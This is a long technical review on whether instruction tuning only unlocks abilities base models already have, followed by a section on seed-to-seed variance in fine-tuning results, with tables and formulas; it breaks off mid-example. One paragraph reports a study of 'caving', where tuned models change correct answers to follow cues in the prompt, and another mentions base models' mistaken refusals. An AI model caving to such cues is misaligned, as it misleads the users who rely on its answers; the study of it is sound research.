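LIMA's examples still paired each instruction with a suitable response, whereas Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed or falsified parts of the instructions. They used a collection of over 800 tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples, and tuned a version of Google's T5 model with 770 million weights. In one experiment, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of allowed labels and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. A model trained and tested this way did about as well as one that received the full definitions. In another, they gave the worked examples in the training prompts wrong answers. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, but correct examples gave a slight advantage from 200 items.

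To find out where the gains came from, Kung and Peng compared the tuned model with random guessing among the allowed labels. Guessing scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. The untuned model scored 12.8%, mostly because only 27% of its answers were allowed labels. After training on one item per task, 97% of its answers were allowed labels and it scored 43%, so it had learned little beyond the answer format. With 200 items per task, it reached 52%, which guessing cannot explain.

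These experiments never removed all the information about the task at once. Prompts with stripped definitions still had two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task, and prompts with wrong examples still had the definition. The results also depend on the tuning data. Alpaca-7B, which had been trained on 52,000 varied instructions, evidently used the content of the definitions, because its score on tasks that require writing text fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when Kung and Peng gave it stripped ones.

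Hewitt and colleagues went further and replaced every instruction in the LIMA data with an empty string, keeping the labels and responses. They call this response tuning. The training program then minimises −log p(response | empty string) instead of −log p(response | instruction). The model learns from this data what good responses look like, but not which instruction each one answers.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* compares each response-tuned model, trained on the LIMA responses without their instructions, with one tuned on the complete LIMA examples. An AI judge picks the better answer, with a correction for length. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% and response-tuned OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 43.7%, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Instructions in the training data therefore help, but the models learned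 most of the behaviour without them.

A base model may already be able to match responses to instructions. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to an instruction's real response with the probability it assigned to a response written for another instruction. Instruction tuning did not improve the results. Base Llama-2-7B assigned the real response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after.

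An invented example shows how response tuning could work. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" a base model gives another request a probability of 50%, a tiramisu recipe 2% and a poem 0.1%. If training makes everything that looks like a response 100 times more likely relative to other text, the ratio of their probabilities becomes 50 to 200 to 10. The recipe is now the most likely of the three, even though training taught the model nothing about tiramisu.

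Some responses begin by restating the question, so the training data could still have contained some instructions. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to find 99 such responses among the 1,030 and rewrite them. OLMo's win rate barely changed, at 43.3%, but the standard deviation over five pairs of training runs rose from 1.7 to 5.3 points. Hewitt and colleagues call this increase curious but don't explain it. Five pairs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

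Even unreadable inputs can be useful for fine-tuning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, converted passages of ordinary web text to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. They then adjusted these numbers so that a training step on them would reduce the model's loss on a reference set as much as possible. The adjusted embeddings, when converted back to the nearest tokens, are a jumble of word fragments in several scripts. The model still had to predict the original, readable tokens.

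Over three runs with Qwen3-8B, training on the unreadable inputs gave 78.1% on MMLU and 93.8% on GSM8K. Training on the original text gave 77.0% and 93.9%, and no further training gave 74.9% and 91.9%. Replacing the inputs with random numbers lowered both scores below those of the model with no further training, so the inputs had to carry information. The experiment shows that useful training inputs need not be readable. However, these models had already been through instruction tuning, and the training text was web pages, not instructions, so the experiment cannot show how a base model comes to follow instructions.

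### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still gives the model a broad sample of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether that breadth was necessary by tuning base models on 374 to 1,000 examples of a single kind of output, such as poems or chess games. The table shows how often each model beat one tuned on the full LIMA data, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, % | OLMo-7B-Feb2024, % |
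|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only to write poems from their titles answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The model trained on chess games was the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves.

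The model trained on school mathematics still imitated the style of its training data closely when a question resembled a mathematics problem. On most other questions it wrote ordinary answers, but often ended them with four hash signs and a number, the format GSM8K uses for final results.

### A prompt or three rules instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, changed no weights. They first measured how much tuning alters a model's choice of tokens. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings. The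 two models differed most near the start of an answer.

This measurement makes the two models look more alike than they would be in use, because the base model always continues from text that the tuned model has written. On its own, the base model might never begin the answer. Hewitt and colleagues add that even when the models agree on most tokens, the remaining differences aren't necessarily simple. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change could still require most of the strong program's skill.

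Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt consisting of a description of a helpful assistant and three questions with example answers. They put it before every user request to the base model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 requests for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average grades.

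| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better than the developers' own tuning. A different set of three examples gave Mistral-7B nearly the same grade, 4.64. The grades probably overstate URIAL's quality, though, because Lin and colleagues modelled its answers on ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary, and AI judges may reward that style. They also found that open models, including those using URIAL, were weak at mathematics and coding, and they suggest that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks.

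Hewitt and colleagues replaced even the prompt's examples with three hand-written rules. Each rule gives scores to tokens, and the software combines them with the base model's predictions at every step:

p(next token) = p_base(next token) × p_rules(next token) / Z

Here p_rules is proportional to e raised to the token's total score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score of −5 therefore divides a token's weight by about 150, relative to a score of 0.

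The first rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. The end marker's score is 15 times the answer's length in tokens divided by 250, which multiplies its weight by about 400 after 100 tokens. The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts at every step. For example, it lowers the scores of "I" and "should", words with which base models began mistaken refusals, and slightly raises those of symbols for headings and lists. The third rule gives every token already used a score of −1.5, which cuts its weight to less than a quarter.

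With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned version, about as many as the best model trained on a narrow task. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks, so the base model must already be able to connect the answer to the question.

The resulting model is still far from a good assistant. It lost three out of four comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the three sample answers in their paper really good. They adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of 56 instructions and reported results only for Llama-2-7B, whose developers may have included instruction data in pretraining. They checked their other experiments with OLMo, but not this one.

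### The case that the ability is already there

Together, these results support the view that a base model can already follow many instructions, and that tuning makes this its default behaviour. If tuning had to build the ability from nothing, it would be hard to explain how a rule about when to stop, or training on poems, could produce it. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites experiments in which Ren and colleagues similarly found that tuning connects instructions to knowledge the model already has instead of adding new knowledge.

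One problem with the hypothesis is that "superficial" can mean that tuning needs few examples, few changed weights or only a prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three on one scale. They define the complexity of a task T, at a score of δ or better and with access to a model's weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ}

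where P is any program that can use the model. The length includes any prompt, training examples or added weights that the program contains, but not the model itself. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit.

On GSM8K, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Reaching the highest scores took more information. Olmo 3 7B needed roughly 600 kilobytes for its best GSM8K result and 3 megabytes for its best IFEval result. For the version with the developers' full post-training, anything beyond about 1 kilobyte made little difference. Some of this drop in the information needed may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both tests. On this account, post-training mainly reduces the information needed to reach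 performance that was already possible.

### What more training adds

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from tests with right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.15, and doubling the data would raise an accuracy of 40% to 46%. Accuracy had not levelled off after 1,000 examples.

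They also sorted the wrong answers by type. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

The two sides reached different conclusions because they judged answers differently, as a direct comparison with LIMA shows. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers with LIMA's own evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. The evaluations of LIMA, URIAL and response tuning all relied on preferences or grades of this kind. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn to act like an assistant from very little data, but weak evidence that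 its answers are as correct as those of a model with more training.

But slow improvement doesn't prove that the ability was missing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that a high score can take more information to reach than a moderate one, which is why their definition includes the score. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) instead counted as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. Such changes were enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but left a gap on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing only the final layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure shows little about what the model already contains.

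Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning helps a model use new knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each, one direct and one that required a further step. One of the two-step questions asked for the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023. They compared the base model with a version trained to reason in steps on older facts. After further training on the events, the reasoning version answered 55% of the two-step questions correctly and the base version 37%.

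Most of that gap existed before the models learned about the events, when the reasoning version scored 27% and the base version 12%. Training on the events helped them about equally, by 28 and 25 points. The difference was clearer when the event was put in the prompt instead. This raised the reasoning version's score by 44 points, to 71%, and the base version's by only 22, to 34%, so tuning had made the model better at using information it was given.

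### Changes inside the network

*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues on how tuning changes a model internally. They found that after tuning, attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier tokens) responded more to relationships involving the instruction, and the layers between them shifted their representations towards the kinds of task that users set. If tuning only changed a model's style, its effects might be smaller or confined to the last layers.

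Two other studies are consistent with this. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how much a model's attention to a sentence changed when an instruction was placed before it. In the base model LLaMA, the effect faded in the deeper layers. In Alpaca and Vicuna, which were tuned from LLaMA, it grew in those layers, and random text in place of the instruction had no such effect. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) located the 20 heads that contribute most to a model's internal representation of a task. In base models, the heads specific to instructions were on average several layers deeper than those specific to worked examples. In post-trained models, both were at almost the same depth.

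All training changes a network somewhere, so these changes don't settle the dispute. It matters more whether tuning builds new mechanisms or redirects existing ones, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) provides evidence for redirection. The researchers studied "caving", where a model changes its answer to follow a cue in the prompt. They used LoRA to tune base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such cues. In chat format, the model then caved at least as often as one tuned on 939,000 examples. Intervening on eight attention heads undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers, while intervening on random heads undid at most 3%. The base model already had these eight heads, and a little tuning was enough to activate them in chats.

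### What a small dataset leaves undetermined

These experiments may have a consequence for predictability, though this is an inference that none of them was designed to test. If very different datasets can all make a model follow instructions, then we can infer little about what else a model learned from the fact that it follows them. A thousand examples cannot cover every kind of request. For the kinds they leave out, the model's behaviour may depend on incidental features of the data, such as GSM8K's hash signs, or on which examples happened to be included.

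In LIMA, adding thirty dialogues to the training data greatly improved the model's conversations, which suggests that a slightly different set of a thousand examples could have produced a noticeably different model. Zhou and colleagues note that unlucky sampling during generation or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer, and that using at least 2,000 examples made results for their smaller model more stable. As training went on, the model's predictions on held-out text got worse while its answers got better, so the researchers chose the final version by hand.

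The caving experiment, by contrast, gave a consistent result. Nothing in the 200 examples taught the model to cave, but when the researchers repeated the training with three random draws of examples, the heads involved became more active than in the fully tuned model every time. Even 200 examples of code raised caving to about the same level as full tuning. When the tuning data don't determine a behaviour, pretraining may determine it, and someone who knows the base model well can then predict the result quite well.

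Researchers could test this inference directly by drawing, say, ten sets of 1,000 examples from a large pool and training several copies of one base model on each set, with different random seeds. They would then score every model on behaviours that all the sets demonstrate and behaviours that none does. If the inference is right, models trained on different sets should agree on the demonstrated behaviours. They should differ on the other behaviours, and by more than models trained on the same set with different seeds. Adding examples of a missing behaviour should then narrow the differences in that behaviour. If the models agree on both kinds of behaviour, the base model is probably responsible, and repeating the experiment with a second base model would help confirm it.

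## Repeated training with only the random seed changed

To measure run-to-run variance, researchers repeat a training recipe with different random seeds and give each resulting model the same test. Because only the seed differs, the spread between the scores is noise. If a new dataset appears to add three points but repeats of the old recipe also differ by three points, one run of each recipe is not enough to show that the new data helped.

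### Two thousand runs of BERT

In an early large experiment, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapted to one classification task at a time. They trained the 340-million-weight version 2,100 times across four tasks, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting values of a new final layer of 2,048 weights. For three tasks they ran every combination of 25 orders and 25 sets of starting values, and for the fourth, SST, they used 15 of each.

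| Task | Best earlier BERT score | Best new run | Standard deviation across runs | RoBERTa, a newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.7 | 91.4 | 6.1 | 90.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 | 86.6 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 62.1 | 67.6 | 10.1 | 68.0 |
| SST (sentiment) | 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.3 | 96.4 |

The best runs beat the earlier published scores on all four tasks, by almost 7 points on RTE, with no change to the model or the training settings. On MRPC, the best BERT run outscored RoBERTa, which was generally a stronger model.

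The standard deviations on the first three tasks are so large because some runs diverged partway through training and ended up near the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. These tasks have between 2,500 and 8,600 training examples, while SST has 67,000. Data order and starting values contributed about equally to the spread, and one set of starting values ranked in the top three on every task. Weak runs could often be identified early, so Dodge and colleagues recommend starting many runs and stopping the least promising ones.

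These effects may differ in size for instruction tuning, but the runs show that a training recipe with good typical results can still fail occasionally.

### Equal scores with different answers

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, looked at individual answers as well as total scores. They did task-specific fine-tuning of two models on twelve tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests, with ten seeds per task. They updated all the weights of RoBERTa-large (about 350 million) and used LoRA for Llama3.2-3B. Their formula for variance takes a square root, so it gives a standard deviation.

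Their measure of individual answers, consistency, is the share of test items on which two runs agree:

consistency(A, B) = (number of items that A and B answer alike) / (number of items)

They averaged it over all 45 pairs of the ten runs. Two models can each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly but agree on only 20% of them, if both are right on that 20% and exactly one is right on each of the rest.

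In the table, "SD" is the standard deviation and "agree" is the consistency. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | RoBERTa score | SD | Agree, % | Llama score | SD | Agree, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.3 | 0.89 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 0.56 | 90.3 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question) | 94.0 | 0.38 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 0.14 | 96.9 |
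| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 89.4 | 0.09 | 96.6 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 95.6 | 0.55 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 0.27 | 98.3 |
| RTE, GLUE version (inference) | 85.0 | 1.48 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 3.34 | 88.8 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 65.6 | 1.32 | 94.0 | 61.3 | 0.88 | 94.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.1 | 7.35 | 86.8 | 72.5 | 1.62 | 81.1 |
| CB (inference) | 94.6 | 3.95 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 2.03 | 89.8 |
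| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 72.9 | 16.67 | 70.1 | 68.7 | 2.77 | 71.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 76.5 | 13.30 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 0.57 | 86.7 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 68.6 | 2.77 | 80.4 | 68.7 | 1.58 | 85.9 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.0 | 16.83 | 64.9 | 84.2 | 5.17 | 86.8 |

On MRPC, Llama's scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, or two to three of the roughly 400 test items. But two runs typically disagreed on about 40 items, so someone who retrained the model would see almost the same score and could easily miss that a tenth of the answers had changed.

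Disagreements of this kind also explain some of the spread in scores. If two runs disagree on a share d of N two-answer items, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run, the scores will have a standard deviation of about √(d/(2N)). For RoBERTa on the GLUE version of RTE, d is 0.089 and N is 277, which gives 1.3 points, close to the 1.48 that Bui and colleagues measured. For MRPC the formula gives 0.9, compared with their measured 0.89. On these two tasks the ten runs may be about equally good, and a longer test would bring their scores closer together.

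For the SuperGLUE version of RTE, by contrast, the formula gives 2.3 points, far below the measured 16.67, so some runs must really have been worse than others. Four runs stuck at 53%, about what guessing would give, and six at 86% would produce nearly the reported mean and standard deviation. The two versions of RTE draw on the same collection of sentence pairs, so the training settings are the most likely reason that only one was stable.

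A handful of seeds can miss such failures. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) used five seeds with RoBERTa and reported a standard deviation of 0.24 on BoolQ. The published version, with ten seeds, reports a standard deviation of 7.35 and a mean 2 points lower. Nine runs at 85.5% and one at 61% would give the published mean and standard deviation, so a single failed run could account for the change, though the training settings may also have differed between versions.

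Llama's scores varied less than RoBERTa's on ten of the twelve tasks. Bui and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits the effect of the seed because it trains only about 2.3 million weights. But the two models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so the experiment cannot isolate LoRA's effect. Llama's individual answers were not consistently more stable than RoBERTa's. Tasks with more training data tended to have smaller spreads in their scores, but the correlation was only −0.39 over eleven tasks, too weak to distinguish from no relationship.

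### The seed table for Tülu 3

Evidence from full instruction tuning is scarcer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) repeated the SFT stage of their open models with different seeds. One run took 6 hours on 32 graphics processors for the 8-billion-weight model and 50 hours on 64 for the 70-billion-weight model. The team also made model soups by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. The scores are averages over development benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety.

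| Seed | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (default) | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| 123 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 456 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| 789 | 59.8 | – |
| 1011 | 59.8 | – |
| Best model soup | 60.2 (seeds 42 and 123) | 72.5 (seeds 123 and 456) |

The standard deviation is 0.13 points for the 8B model and 1.3 points for the 70B model. The data and tests were the same, but the 70B model had a lower learning rate. Three runs are few, but they are enough to show that larger models are not always more stable.

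An average over a dozen benchmarks also hides changes in individual scores, because a gain on one can cancel a loss on another. If twelve benchmarks varied independently and by similar amounts, their average would vary less than a third as much as each one. The 8B model's scores on mathematics or safety could therefore vary more between seeds than its average in the table does.

Even 0.13 points is enough to matter for some choices developers make. When Lambert and colleagues compared five chat templates on an earlier 8B setup, the best three scored 53.0, 52.9 and 52.8. The 8B model's scores differed more between seeds than these three scores did from each other. The Llama 3 template scored 51.6, far enough behind for the difference to be credible.

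Lambert and colleagues chose the best single run at each size as their final SFT model because the best soup did not always beat it. They used seed 123 for the 8B model and seed 456 for the 70B model. The soups in the table were also the best of those they tried, so luck may have raised those scores too.

### Why the best run overstates the recipe

Choosing the best run makes sense for people who download the 70B model, but its score of 72.6 overstates how well the recipe typically performs. The three runs averaged 71.5, which is a better estimate of what a fourth run would score.

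The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. If F(x) is the probability that one run scores below x, the probability that all n runs score below x is F(x)ⁿ. The best of five runs has an even chance of exceeding the value for which F(x)⁵ = 0.5, so F(x) = 0.87. Its typical position is thus the 87th percentile of what the recipe produces. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

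E[best of n] = μ + cₙσ

where cₙ depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cₙ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.51 |

With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best of three runs will on average score 1.1 points above the mean, and the best of ten will score 2 points above it. A team that runs its own method ten times, keeps the best score, and runs a rival method once can therefore expect to win by 2 points even when the methods are equally good. Chatterjee and colleagues tried 35 loss weightings, and the best of 35 runs will on average score about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation between seeds were half a point, their best run would be expected to beat the conventional run by about one point even if the weightings made no difference.

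The formula assumes a symmetrical distribution, and failed runs break that assumption. They lower the mean and increase the standard deviation without raising the best score. For the 625 CoLA runs of Dodge and colleagues, the formula would put the best run about 30 points above the mean, which is far too much. Reporting how often runs fail and how the successful ones score is more informative in such cases.

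Picking the run with the best score can also reward luck on the test questions. When runs differ mainly because the test is short, as they seem to on the GLUE version of RTE, the top-scoring run has no real advantage and will probably lose its lead on new questions. Choosing a run on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes this part of the bias, but if the runs really differ, the score will still describe an unusually good run.

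### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) discovered the problem midway through the project described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They were training open models to write out their reasoning in Greek, but accuracy did not rise above the original model's. They suspected the data and built five more datasets. They retrained one configuration with different seeds only after none of these helped.

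That configuration used LoRA to tune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 59,107 examples of reasoning in Greek. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 4 billion of its roughly 36 billion weights for each token. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested each copy with greedy decoding on the same 1,000 Greek items. The overall score is the mean of the scores on three tests, in mathematics, commonsense and logic.

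| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every accuracy difference the project had found between datasets and training schedules was smaller than that range. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions they had already written down, including one about data selection. The one accuracy effect they kept, about training phases, is based on 15 separately trained models. A difference smaller than the seed range may still be real, but a single run of each setup cannot establish it.

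Most of the noise came from the logic test. With equal weights, the scores in the table imply that the other two tests together averaged 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6, a range of only 2.3 points. Each logic item has the answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the logic score is the average of the success rates for the three. Changing the seed cut one model's success rate on "true" items from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model started answering "unknown" instead, while its success rates on the other items did not change. A drop of that size lowers the overall score by about 7.5 points, since "true" items count for a third of the logic score and logic counts for a third of the overall score. A shift in how readily the model gives one answer could therefore produce nearly all of the 7.7-point range, and a benchmark that gave logic less weight would have appeared much less noisy.

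The format failures are more directly relevant to controllability. Every prompt asked for the final answer on a line with a set wording, and the share of answers without that line ranged from 3% to 41% depending on the seed.

All three copies reasoned in Greek, as in every reasoning example they were trained on, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that behaviour such as the language and length of reasoning is stable under a change of seed that makes accuracy unusable. They rely more on length because, as they acknowledge, a share already at 100% has little room to vary. But the standard deviation of the three lengths is 7% of their mean, compared with 6% for the accuracy scores, so length was no steadier than accuracy in relative terms.

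Tuning cut the median length from 1,010 words to about 150, a change roughly 80 times the standard deviation between seeds. One run is enough to detect an effect that large, as it was for the jump in FLAN's translation scores. The changes in accuracy, however, were about as large as the noise or smaller.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

A team that wants to compare two recipes can train n copies with each and compare the mean scores. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, each mean has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between the two means has a variance of 2σ²/n. More runs therefore shrink the noise, but only with the square root of their number. To detect a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level with a 90% chance of success, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula

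n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 1.28 sets the chance of missing a real difference. The largest single comparison in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's work showed a difference of 6.3 points. With σ = 4.4, the term in brackets is 3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3 = 2.26. Squaring it gives 5.1 and doubling that gives 10.2, so each recipe needs 11 seeds. For a difference of 3.2 points, the term is 4.46 and the result is 39.7, so each recipe needs 40 seeds. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not run enough seeds for either difference.

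The figures of 11 and 40 are uncertain because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from three runs. The 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point difference would take 3 seeds per recipe at the lower end and about 400 at the upper end. The interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, and two runs near 76 and one at 68.7 are little evidence of that. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the pattern looks more like an occasional failure, in roughly one run out of three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

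They measured the noise on one configuration of one Qwen model and acknowledge that they are assuming the 7.7-point range also applies to their OpenAI and Nvidia models and to other recipes. They also leave open whether mixture-of-experts models vary more between seeds than models that use all their weights for every token.

The same formula gives very different answers for the Tülu 3 models. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points with the 8B model would take 4 seeds per recipe. Detecting a full point with the 70B model would take 38 seeds per recipe, or 76 runs for two recipes. At 3,200 processor-hours per run, that one comparison would take about 243,000 processor-hours.

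### Smaller spreads in other 2026 experiments

Two other papers from 2026 report seed effects well below 4.4 points. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model that had already been through instruction tuning. They do not state the number of seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.89 points on GPQA (difficult science questions), 1.02 on MMLU and 0.51 on USMLE (medical exam questions). GPQA had only about 200 test questions, so 1.89 points is about four answers. MMLU had 14,000 questions, too many for scattered disagreements between runs to explain a deviation of a full point, so those runs must have differed in quality.

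Lyu and colleagues describe the variation as relatively small and say that it leaves their main conclusions unchanged, but it does change a minor one. In their main results, a single tuned model scored 46.89 on MMLU, just above the 46.77 the model scored before this tuning. Over several seeds, the tuned models averaged 46.21, which suggests a small loss rather than a small gain.

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with three seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.4 points at the peak of training, and the spread was wider on a second medical test. Unlike ordinary SFT, their method has the model write an answer, then pushes its predictions towards those of a frozen copy that is also given the grading criteria. They updated all the weights, so there were no new matrices with random starting values.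 They sensibly use the measured spread to treat differences of less than one point as ties.

Scoring each run by its best checkpoint may also make the spread look smaller, because a run that deteriorates late in training keeps its earlier, higher score. Dodge and colleagues found that runs ended up closer together when they evaluated each one more often and kept its best checkpoint.

| Source | Model and training | Seeds | What the score covers | SD, points |
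|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, all weights | 10 | One task at a time | 0.06 to 16.8 |
| Bui and colleagues | Llama3.2-3B, LoRA | 10 | One task at a time | 0.09 to 5.2 |
| Lambert and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 5 | Average of a benchmark suite | 0.13 |
| Lambert and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, all weights | 3 | Average of a benchmark suite | 1.3 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, LoRA | 3 | Average of three tests | 4.4 |
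| Lyu and colleagues | OLMoE, LoRA | Not stated | One benchmark at a time | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 3 | One medical benchmark | About 0.4 |

No single feature of the training explains these differences. LoRA and the mixture-of-experts design each appear with both small and large spreads. The breadth of the test probably explains part of the pattern, since a swing on one benchmark changes the average of a broad suite less than it changes an average of three. But the two Tülu 3 models were tested on the same suite, and their spreads still differed tenfold.

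A small spread across a few runs doesn't rule out occasional failures. If a recipe fails in one run out of ten, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and five will all succeed 59% of the time. The results for the 8B Tülu 3 model and for Rezaei and colleagues' method could therefore come from recipes that almost never fail or from recipes that fail fairly often. With a failure rate of one in ten, it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

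## Experiments that separate the sources of randomness

Changing the random seed usually changes both the data order and some starting weights, so the spread across seeds cannot show which matters more. Dodge and colleagues separated the two for BERT by training with every combination of a set of data orders and a set of starting weights. This is impractical with many factors, since five factors with ten settings each would take 100,000 runs, so other experiments test only a sample of the combinations.

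### Wording, choice and order in one formula

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, divided the variation in a prompted model's accuracy into the parts due to the wording of the instruction, the choice of worked examples and the order of those examples. They compared untuned models with models trained with in-context tuning, which uses the same loss as instruction tuning but includes a few worked examples in each training prompt, along with the instruction and a new input. The training program draws a new wording and new examples for every item.

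Write μ for the accuracy that a model reaches with instruction wording I, example set S and example order σ. With E for an average and Var for a variance, the total variance is

Var(μ) = Var_I(E[μ | I]) + E_I(Var_S(E[μ | I, S])) + E_{I,S}(Var_σ(μ | I, S))

The first term is the variance between wordings, after averaging each wording's accuracy over all examples and orders. The second measures how much accuracy varies between example sets when the wording is fixed, with each set averaged over its orders. The third measures how much accuracy varies between orders when both the wording and the examples are fixed.

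An invented case with two wordings, two example sets and two orders shows the arithmetic.

| Accuracy, % | Set 1, order a | Set 1, order b | Set 2, order a | Set 2, order b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Wording B | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

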